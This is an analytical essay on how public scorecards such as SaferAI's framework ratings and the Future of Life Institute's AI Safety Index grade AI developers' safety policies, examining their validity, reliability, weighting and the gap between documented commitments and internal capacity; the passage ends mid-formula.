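# Scored checklists and audits as measures of AI developers' internal safety controls

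## What scored checklists are meant to measure

In a scored checklist, an assessor uses evidence to mark each criterion on a list, then combines the marks into a score or grade. Organisations outside the AI industry now use such checklists to judge how well the companies that build the most capable AI models limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Two non-profit organisations publish these assessments. SaferAI rates the companies' written safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades a wider range of practices. Both organisations have little access to information from inside the companies.

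One criterion on SaferAI's list reads, "The company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources." It requires a manager who oversees the risk process without personally owning the risks, and who has the staff to do the job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied this criterion and 64 others to the policies of twelve developers. Eight developers scored 0% on it. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for having similar roles, and Anthropic got 75%.

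Anthropic's mark of 75% is based on two passages from the May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced. They commit the company to keeping a post called the Responsible Scaling Officer and list the officer's duties, which include approving training and deployment decisions and overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". The assessors did not give full marks because they could not tell whether the officer makes the risky decisions or independently challenges the people who do. The mark therefore shows that Anthropic publicly described such a post, in more detail than the other eleven companies did. It is not known how many people work for the officer or whether the officer has ever rejected a model. The phrase about resources describes one of the officer's duties and gives no staff numbers.

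A score of zero also reflects only what a developer has written. Amazon scored 0% because the assessors found no mention of a risk officer in its policy, but it may well employ one. A second scorecard does not necessarily add evidence about what a developer does in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet for its graders, records that the duties of Anthropic's officer are clearly defined. That finding is also based on what Anthropic wrote about the post, and it could be made without observing the officer's work.

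### One control, four questions

A reader might take a score of 75% to describe a commitment the developer has published, a procedure that exists inside the company, the company's capacity to carry it out, or the safety that results. A developer can easily have some of these without the others.

Suppose a developer requires a named reviewer to sign off a model's risk assessment before the model enters internal use. Internal use begins when the company's own staff and software start working with the model, often well before the public can. The rule is an internal control, a procedure inside an organisation for preventing, detecting or correcting a specific failure. Here the failure is that a dangerous model starts running on the company's systems before anyone has judged the danger. Controls like this matter more as models advance, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an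 internal audit function* (2025), because risks at the frontier depend increasingly on how the organisation works and less on isolated faults in a model.

When a control is a published commitment, an outsider can check whether it appears in the company's policy and how firmly the company worded it. SaferAI's assessors score "we will" higher than "we may consider" because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something.

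The procedure consists of a form, a person named on it, and a step in the release process that keeps access to the model locked until that person signs. Someone has to look at internal documents and access records to find out whether it exists. A developer could have all of this without publishing anything about it, and would then score below a rival that has only published a sentence describing such a procedure.

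Administrative capacity is the staff, skill, time, information and authority that an organisation has for carrying out its own procedures. Our reviewer needs hours to read the assessment and enough technical knowledge to notice that a test was too easy. She needs the raw results as well as the summary from the team that wants to use the model, and the authority to make a refusal binding. Suppose that in January she has two analysts and a week for each model, but in September she has no analysts and one afternoon for each. The policy is the same in both months, and the log has a signature for every model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, has separate headings for defining responsibilities and allocating appropriate resources.

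Assessors can sometimes judge formal authority, one part of capacity, from a company's documents, but policies usually contain less about hours and headcount. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews risk reports and advises the company's leaders, and SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on its criterion for an advisory committee. But OpenAI's policy also lets its leaders decide without the group, and SaferAI gave the company 50% on a separate criterion about people who can challenge management.

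Safety is even further removed from what a checklist measures. A careful reviewer with enough time can approve a dangerous model if the tests miss the dangerous ability, and a model that nobody reviewed can turn out harmless because it was too weak to hurt anyone. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the control works, and waiting for better evidence is risky. Older high-risk industries improved by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some of the harms from AI could be irreversible.

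The Future of Life Institute's index partly reflects this distinction. Among its six domains, "Safety Frameworks" covers published policies, "Risk Assessment" covers assessments that companies have carried out, and "Current Harms" covers demonstrated outcomes, such as results on standard safety tests. Capacity has no domain of its own but can still affect grades, as when reviewers slightly raised those of the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for having dedicated safety teams.

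The same index contains a real case close to the sign-off rule. OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use." This describes OpenAI's practice but leaves open whether someone inside the company had reviewed the model first. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use, which gave the reviewers something more specific to criticise than they had for companies that didn't disclose the order of events. The Institute went on to recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand.

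### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Most of the documents that SaferAI and others score are safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

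The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them at stated points (typically during training, before deployment and after it), and sets out which safeguards must be in place once a model has those abilities. If the safeguards fall short, development or deployment should stop. A framework usually also has a part on governance, which covers who decides, who may object, and what role the risk officer, the board or outsiders have.

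Governments turned the idea into something close to an industry norm. In 2023 the UK government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and supported the request with *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. The larger step came on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, when 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set up accountable governance structures and to be open about their approach to safety. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. More companies had joined by February 2025.

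The commitments were voluntary, and compliance was uneven. Twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, while six signatories, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had not. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relayed a Politico report that three of them had yet to give that access by late April 2024.

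Outsiders score documents because documents are what they can get. Sign-off logs, staffing plans and committee minutes stay inside the company. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Assessors can look for indicators, which are observable facts that stand for something they cannot observe directly.

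Some of these proxies are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. The Institute cannot see what a company spends on protecting its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, so it looks at how the company assesses the cybersecurity risks its models pose. A company could be very good at testing whether its models can hack while being careless about who can copy their weights.

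### Validity and reliability

A score is valid if it measures what the assessor wants to know, and reliable if another assessor with the same evidence would give the same score. A checklist can be reliable without being valid. For example, two people who count how often the word "safety" appears in a company's framework will get the same number, but they will learn almost nothing about the company.

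A score's validity depends on which of the four things the reader takes it to measure. The 75% for Anthropic's risk officer is a plausible measure of a published commitment, but as a measure of the officer's capacity it is close to a guess. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they take frameworks at face value, they may underrate a developer with strong practices and sparse documentation, and overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. Their example of the latter is xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. They defend the low marks on the ground that companies ought to document these practices publicly, so a gap in the text is itself a fault. That seems right if the aim is to hold companies to account, but it doesn't help readers who want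 to know what companies do internally.

Even as measures of what a developer has committed to, scored checklists are limited because their criteria reward having a process, regardless of its quality. A developer can earn marks for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that dangerous models fall below it, or earn marks for committing to an outside audit but hire auditors who lack the expertise.

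SaferAI's marking scale makes its scores needlessly easy to misread. The description of a 75% mark includes "Implementation appears thorough with minor gaps remaining", but the assessors looked only at frameworks, which contain no record of implementation. A reader who looks up what 75% means could reasonably conclude that SaferAI had checked implementation.

The assessors acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is a matter of judgement. One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the checklist's four parts, and another did so for the governance part. Two more then reviewed all the marks, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This process should produce consistent marks across companies, but it is a weaker test of reliability than having two people score the same framework independently, because a reviewer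 who starts from a colleague's 50% will tend to ask only whether 50% is defensible. SaferAI's main protection against unreliable marks is that it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each one, so readers can redo any of them.

The Future of Life Institute relies on a panel of seven experts, who each decide how to weigh the indicators within a domain. It averages their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts agreed. They differed on at least one point, which was how to assess developers when almost nothing is public about their treatment of whistleblowers. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported either.

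Reliability and validity can also conflict. In its first round, in 2024, SaferAI scored everything a company had made public, including research papers and model cards. It later scored only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and would have gained from volume alone, and partly because companies may have since dropped practices described in old papers. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also removes most of what an outsider could have learned about the procedures companies use.

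Two scorecards can disagree without either being unreliable. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, another public scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference to having scored explicit commitments in frameworks, where Meta was more specific, while other scorecards also count things like safety research. This is reasonable, but it means that neither ranking shows which company is safer.

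### Who uses the scores

Regulators have the most direct use for frameworks, because legislators have begun to attach legal duties to them. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that also cover internal use. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A regulator needs commitments precise enough that it can tell when a company has broken them. A checklist can help find the vague ones, but to show that a company broke a precise one, the regulator needs evidence about the procedure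 itself.

Investors want to know how exposed they are to a costly failure, and customers who build products on a model want to know which operational and legal risks they inherit. Both questions are about capacity and safety, where the marks are weakest, and an overall score can hide the details. SaferAI, for example, gives the risk officer 16.7% of the weight in a subsection that makes up a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. If Anthropic abolished the post, the lost marks on that criterion would lower its overall score of 34% by about 0.6 percentage points.

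Journalists mostly need a figure they can compare between companies and over time, so reliability matters more to them than to anyone else. Small changes deserve caution. For example, the Institute's summary table for summer 2026 shows OpenAI falling from C+ to C with 2.28 points, but the text of the same publication gives it a C+ for the same score.

Developers themselves can use the itemised marks. SaferAI published 780 of them, one for each company on each criterion, with suggestions for improvement. When one company has already made a commitment, its rivals will find it hard to dismiss as impractical. The vagueness that frustrates regulators may be tolerable for this purpose. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks suit a company still working out its own risk management better than they suit outsiders who want to hold it to account. A developer has little need for an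 outsider's mark on capacity, since it can count its own reviewers.

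## How the public scorecards of AI developers are built

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute use much of the same public material but score it differently. SaferAI's researchers score 65 narrow criteria and combine the scores with fixed weights, so anyone can recalculate the result. The Institute gives outside experts extensive evidence and asks them for letter grades. Both methods end in an average, and SaferAI's top-ranked company depends on the type of average used.

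### The AI Safety Index, from evidence to grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came out in July and is the latest of the four that the Future of Life Institute lists. It covers nine companies, which the Institute chose mainly from a public leaderboard of model quality. The Institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily.

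The Institute's staff sort the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts test a model before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether the published framework has measurable thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Controls on misaligned models during internal use |
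| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes its system prompts |

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition so that readers could follow a company over time, and added two, on major safety incidents and military use. Some indicators measure conduct, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while others are closer to measures of cooperation or opinion. A developer with excellent internal controls could do badly on two of the indicators under Information Sharing: whether it answered the Institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

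The survey is the Institute's main way of getting facts that companies have not published. The Institute emailed its 35 questions to the companies on 20 April 2026. Sixteen are about whistleblowing policies, six about external testing before release and only three about internal deployment. This year the Institute also asked about each outside tester's ties to the company, including money, governance and commercial dependence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. A company that doesn't reply can score lower both on the indicator for answering the survey and wherever its answers would have filled a gap in the evidence.

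Seven experts then grade the companies, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager. They work from grading sheets that explain each indicator and give the evidence on each company. The sheets also summarise the relevant laws in Europe, China and several US states, but the experts do not have to use those laws as a standard. Each expert grades only the domains that match their expertise, and gives each company one letter per domain. The letters are meant to reflect absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A, or all nine could get an F.

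The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one expert may treat whistleblower protection as the most important part of governance while another gives more weight to the company's legal structure. This lets experts use their knowledge, but two experts who agree on every fact can still give different grades. The Institute acknowledges the tension between this freedom and consistency.

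The Institute then converts the experts' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B is worth 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. It averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing for about 1.7%.

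The Institute appears to round down when it converts scores back to letters, which can change a developer's grade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's score in Risk Assessment as 2.54. That is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the Institute reports it as a C+. The overall grades in the Institute's summary table also fit this rule. If the Institute does round down, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 is a C, 0.02 points short of a C+, and the C+ in the Institute's text is probably a slip. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 points short of a B-. If five experts graded a domain, OpenAI would have received a C+ overall had two of them raised its grade there by one step.

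All of this describes companies up to 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. The industry moves so fast that grades can be out of date by the time they are published. For the December 2025 edition, the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November and warned readers that the grades did not account for new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

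The choice of panel members may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. A strict panel would lower everyone's grades without necessarily changing the ranking. The ranking would change if the panel were especially strict about something only some companies do, which is roughly what Mistral alleges. Mistral, which releases the weights of its models, told Axios that the Index penalises open developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need.

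Mistral's objection is reasonable for some of the indicators. Companies score higher on one if they protect against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But releasing the weights does not stop a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral promised a framework at Seoul but has not published one.

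### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported overall scores from 8% to 35% for the twelve frameworks available in October 2025. A revised version, with "Providers" replacing "Companies" in the title, covers the same frameworks and reports scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

The researchers took their criteria from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, who had adapted risk-management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a developer finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it would measure whether it is near that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and their monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object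 and who checks. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was.

Each criterion has a checklist and a scale with descriptions for seven scores (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%). The researchers made the steps smaller at the ends because they think distinguishing a bare mention from no mention takes more precision than distinguishing between middling answers.

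One criterion requires a developer to state in words how much risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. xAI gave numbers (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but got 50% because its limit covers misuse but not loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. A stricter criterion requires a limit that combines severity with probability, and no developer scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, which came as close as any developer, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of such harm it would tolerate.

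For some criteria, developers can earn full marks in more than one way. For example, a developer that does not test its own models rigorously can still score well by having outsiders test them, because the researchers count the higher of the two scores. Two researchers gave the initial marks and two others reviewed them. The team also changed marks when a developer updated its framework during the study. They wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions on just over 100 pages of frameworks.

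Eight of the twelve developers scored 20% or less. To judge how much better developers could do using only existing practices, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a developer would get if it matched the highest mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion. The ceiling is 54%, three times the median score.

A framework combining the best parts of all twelve developers' frameworks would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Most of the governance provisions that SaferAI wants therefore already appear in at least one framework, and other developers could copy them. The combined framework would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, and would include little about how much risk is acceptable or how to tell whether safeguards keep risk below that level. These scores assume that provisions from different companies would work together, which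 nobody has tried.

Within governance, the developers have mostly written down how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. They have written much less about who checks the decision. Eight scored 0% for an executive risk officer, and the median score for a management-level risk committee is also 0%. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, is the only developer with a full committee of this kind and scored 90% on that criterion.

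Internal audit is nearly as rare. Seven developers got 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the same independent internal audit as the rest of the company. The assessors did not give it full marks because they could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks and safeguards or only check whether staff had followed the rules. G42 got 25% for promising internal compliance audits, Anthropic got 25% for some independent validation and compliance reviews, and Google DeepMind and xAI got 10% each.

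Scores for external review were somewhat higher. G42 got 90% for committing to annual outside audits and expert advice. Anthropic got 75% for third-party reviews about once a year, which it limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That is a high mark for a review that does not assess whether the safeguards work, and the reason given for the mark is more useful on that question than the mark itself.

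G42 placed third, but SaferAI helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues note in a footnote. When an organisation publishes its marking criteria and helps a company draft the document it then marks, the company is likely to do well. The high marks may be fair, since the assessors publish their reasons and G42 did make the commitments. But G42 also received the top mark on several criteria, including risk committees and external audit, so part of the peer ceiling comes from a text that SaferAI helped to write.

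SaferAI has been rating developers since 2024. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an edition from July 2025 that already had 65 criteria. It described a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its mitigation measures in an exemplary way, although the assessors had read only the policies. SaferAI's own wording is easy to misread this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The study's figures predate both that update and the new framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026.

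### Other scorecards

Several other projects have scored AI developers with narrower aims. Stanford researchers lead the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which uses 100 yes-or-no indicators of what a company discloses about its models, from training data to effects after release. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Because the index claims to measure only disclosure, the gap between public documents and internal practice is less of a problem for it than for the other scorecards. Its scores become misleading when readers treat them as measures of safety.

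Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. But the researchers could score only public evidence, and companies have good reason not to publish details of their security. A low score therefore probably reveals less about a company's actual practice on weight security than on the other promises.

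Researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone and last updated it in September 2025. It covers what companies do about catastrophic risk in general, including their frameworks. New assessments continue to appear. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment by the University of California, Berkeley, of risk management at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others.

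The idea of grading frameworks goes back at least to Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), whose *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposed seven criteria, 21 indicators and grades from A to F. They suggested that others grade companies through surveys, structured rounds of expert judgement or audits, but did not grade any themselves. One criterion, empowerment, concerned whether the people who carry out a framework would have the resources and autonomy to do it. This comes close to administrative capacity. An auditor with access to staff and budgets could assess it, but someone reading a framework from outside could do little more than check whether the company had mentioned it.

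### How aggregation decides rank

In SaferAI's results, Anthropic scores one percentage point higher than OpenAI. Anthropic is ahead on treatment and governance, and OpenAI on identification and analysis, so their order depends on how one combines the four scores. The table compares the arithmetic mean, which SaferAI uses, with two alternatives. All three are calculated from the rounded dimension scores.

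| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.25 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 12 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
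| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |

With an arithmetic mean, a point gained in one dimension makes up for a point lost in another, whether the company gains it where it is already strong or where it is very weak. Anthropic's 14-point lead in governance more than offsets its deficits of six points in identification and seven in analysis, and its three-point lead in treatment widens its overall lead.

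The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. For Anthropic this is (26 × 21 × 41 × 49)^(1/4), or about 32.4, and for OpenAI it is about 33.0, so OpenAI comes first. High scores can still offset a low one, but the lower it is, the higher they have to be. An extra point in risk analysis, where Anthropic has 21, would raise its geometric mean by about 0.38, compared with 0.16 for an extra point in governance, where it has 49. A zero in any of the four areas would make a company's overall score zero.

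Ranking developers by their lowest dimension score prevents a high score in one dimension from offsetting a low score in another. OpenAI would rank above Anthropic, 28% to 21%, and Anthropic's governance score would have no effect. xAI would lose the most, because SaferAI gave it 5% for risk treatment. It ties with NVIDIA in the published scores, but under this rule it would share last place among the twelve developers with Cohere.

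Which of these is right depends on how the controls work together. If a developer filters out dangerous requests and also monitors accounts for people who get past the filters, good monitoring can partly make up for weak filters, so some kind of average is reasonable. SaferAI's dimensions look more like successive steps in one procedure. If a developer never identifies a risk, it will not set a threshold for it, and the safeguards that the threshold should trigger will never take effect, however good they are on paper. This favours the geometric mean or the lowest score over the arithmetic mean.

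There are still practical reasons to keep the arithmetic mean, which is easy to follow and uses every mark. The lowest score ignores three quarters of the information and lets one doubtful judgement decide a company's place. The geometric mean works poorly across individual criteria, because a single zero makes the whole score zero and nearly every company has a zero somewhere. An assessor who wanted to limit how far high scores offset low ones could use the arithmetic mean within each dimension and the geometric mean across dimensions.

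Even with the arithmetic mean, Anthropic's lead depends on the weights. OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. The lead also depends on individual judgements. The assessors say that the boundary between a mark of 25% and one of 50% is a matter of judgement. On a criterion of average weight, which makes up about 1.5% of the total, moving between those marks changes the overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such changes in OpenAI's favour would close the gap. The two companies are more accurately described as level, with different strengths.

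The Institute's method has the same property, but outsiders have less chance to test it. The method puts Anthropic's D+ for existential safety and its B+ for information sharing into one average. If the Institute ranked companies by their worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie on D+, Google DeepMind would have a D, and the other six would fail. Existential safety would then decide the ranking, which may suit readers who think no amount of transparency makes up for having no plan to control a superhuman system.

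### Why scorecards disagree

The averaging rule cannot explain why SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it only 5%, the disagreement described in the last section. In SaferAI's results, Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind under all three rules in the table. Changing the weights of the four dimensions could reverse that order, for example if risk treatment counted for more than about a third. But it could not bring Meta down to 5%, because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component, and Meta's lowest dimension score is 15%.

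Research on corporate sustainability ratings offers a way to break such disagreements down. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examined six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance, and found that their scores had an average correlation of only 0.54. It attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement (how raters assess the same attribute), 38% to scope (which attributes they include) and 6% to the weights they assign.

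Scope is probably the largest reason Meta's results differ between scorecards, since AI Lab Watch looks beyond frameworks. Meta's commitments to model threats and monitor models after release helped it in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, while Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Differences in measurement probably contribute too, because an assessor can judge a company's risk assessment by what its policy promises or by the tests it has reported.

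The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain allows a closer comparison with SaferAI's ratings because its scope is nearly the same. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but had its own experts do the grading. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, whereas SaferAI had rated Meta higher. SaferAI and the experts both credited Meta's threat modelling, and both credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so the experts may have given these strengths different weight. However, both companies had updated their frameworks by the time the experts graded them in June 2026, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

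The borrowing also makes agreement between the scorecards less informative. The Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for its Existential Safety domain, adding newer work and more companies. If all three scorecards put Anthropic near the top, this is partly because they draw on the same documents and partly because they draw on each other.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to rate it higher in each category. The Institute's experts may be more prone to this than SaferAI's assessors, because they give one letter grade for a whole domain and most of them already know the companies well. SaferAI's assessors have to give a reason for each narrow mark, which makes it harder for a general impression to influence their scores.

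### Stated limits and the case for publishing

The scorers acknowledge weaknesses in their methods, including the two described in the last section (unverified company claims and credit for processes of unknown quality). The Institute also warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. SaferAI's assessors concede that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments for the sake of their reputation, and that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell which companies follow through.

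Where a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, as in California, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague, and a vague framework scores badly. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of accountability. That principle is hard to fault, but the incentive to be vague makes a low score ambiguous, because the company may manage risk poorly, or it may manage risk well and be careful about what it commits to in writing.

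The assessors argue for publishing anyway mostly because of the incentives it creates. Companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential hires, so a public ranking gives the weaker ones a reason to catch up. Fixed criteria also let outsiders notice when a company weakens its commitments. The assessors suggest that moving from the median to the peer ceiling could make AI development substantially safer, provided that better frameworks go with lower risk, which their study assumes but does not test.

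So far there is only modest evidence that the incentives work. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As a sign that they care, he said more than half had replied, after little interest at first. But he is describing his own project, and a company may answer a survey because its public relations staff want a better grade. Interest can also fade. xAI did not return the survey this year for the first time since the first edition.

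A stronger argument for publishing is that some findings require no access to a company. SaferAI checked whether each of twelve developers promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference or suppression, and all of them scored 0%. Nobody has to take a company's word for this result, because the finding is that the promise is missing. Any of the developers could make that promise at any time.

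## How a score can rise while capacity falls

A public ranking gives an AI developer a reason to improve whatever the assessors read. They mostly read documents, so the easiest way to raise the score is often to write another document. The score can then rise while the company's administrative capacity falls.

### Two formulas and a hypothetical company

A scored checklist is a weighted sum. If x₁ is the mark for the first item, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully documented, and w₁ is that item's weight, then the score for a list of n items is

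S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the weights add up to 1. Capacity is harder to write down, but a workable measure is

C = H / D

where D is the number of decisions the company makes in a year and H is the number of hours that qualified people with the authority to stop those decisions spend on them. An hour from someone who can't follow the test results doesn't count towards H. Neither does an hour from someone whose objection the company is free to ignore.

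The two formulas have no term in common, so S and C can move in opposite directions. Suppose a hypothetical company is scored on a checklist of 20 equally weighted items. At first it documents 8 items and scores 40%. It has 30 reviewers and launches 12 products a year, or 2.5 reviewers per launch. Two years later it documents 15 items and scores 75%, but it now has 20 reviewers and 40 launches a year, or 0.5 reviewers per launch.

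If reviewers work only on launches, each launch used to get 30 person-months of review and now gets six. Capacity per launch has therefore fallen by four fifths, though the number of reviewers has fallen by only a third. Most of the drop comes from the extra launches. Even with all 30 reviewers still in place, the company would have only 0.75 reviewers per launch, and it would need 100 reviewers to get back to 2.5.

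Adding staffing to the checklist would barely change the result. Suppose one of the eight items the company first met was "enough reviewers for the workload", and the assessors marked it correctly both times. The company would lose that mark and finish with 14 items instead of 15, but its score would still rise from 40% to 70%.

Reviewers per launch is a crude measure. Six months may be plenty for a minor update, good automated tests can let one reviewer do the work of several, and some of the new procedures might save time. But each reviewer would have to become five times as productive to make up the difference, and an assessor who reads only the company's policies cannot tell whether that has happened.

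### Why the gap opens

Writing a document usually takes less work than doing what it describes. A company writes a sign-off rule once, but it has to carry out the sign-offs at every launch. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a sociological paper on why organisations adopt the structures they do, remarked that it takes little energy to assemble an organisation from the standard parts lying around in society. An AI developer can start with METR's sample policy, competitors' frameworks and SaferAI's published suggestions. The ease of writing documents matters most when the company gets the same credit whether or not it carries out the procedure. If a regulator can fine the company for breaking its own rule, or an outsider checks the sign-offs, writing the rule also commits the company to doing the work.

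A rule can also stay on a company's website after its author has resigned and the analysts have moved to other projects. The company can then keep its marks without paying or replacing the staff it needs to maintain its capacity. Outsiders are least likely to notice when the policy names a post instead of a person and has no expiry date, because they can't see that the post is empty. They would be more likely to notice if the company had to reissue the rule every year with the name of the person responsible and the number of launches that person had reviewed.

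Third, people put their effort into whatever earns a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this makes a reward harmful. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The model assumes that the contractor cares only about total effort, will put in a certain amount for a fixed fee, and will divide it however the homeowner asks. Once the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on speed earns extra money, so the contractor stops spending any on care. If a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

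That result depends on speed and care competing for the same hours. In a more general version, where one task is measurable and the other is not, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

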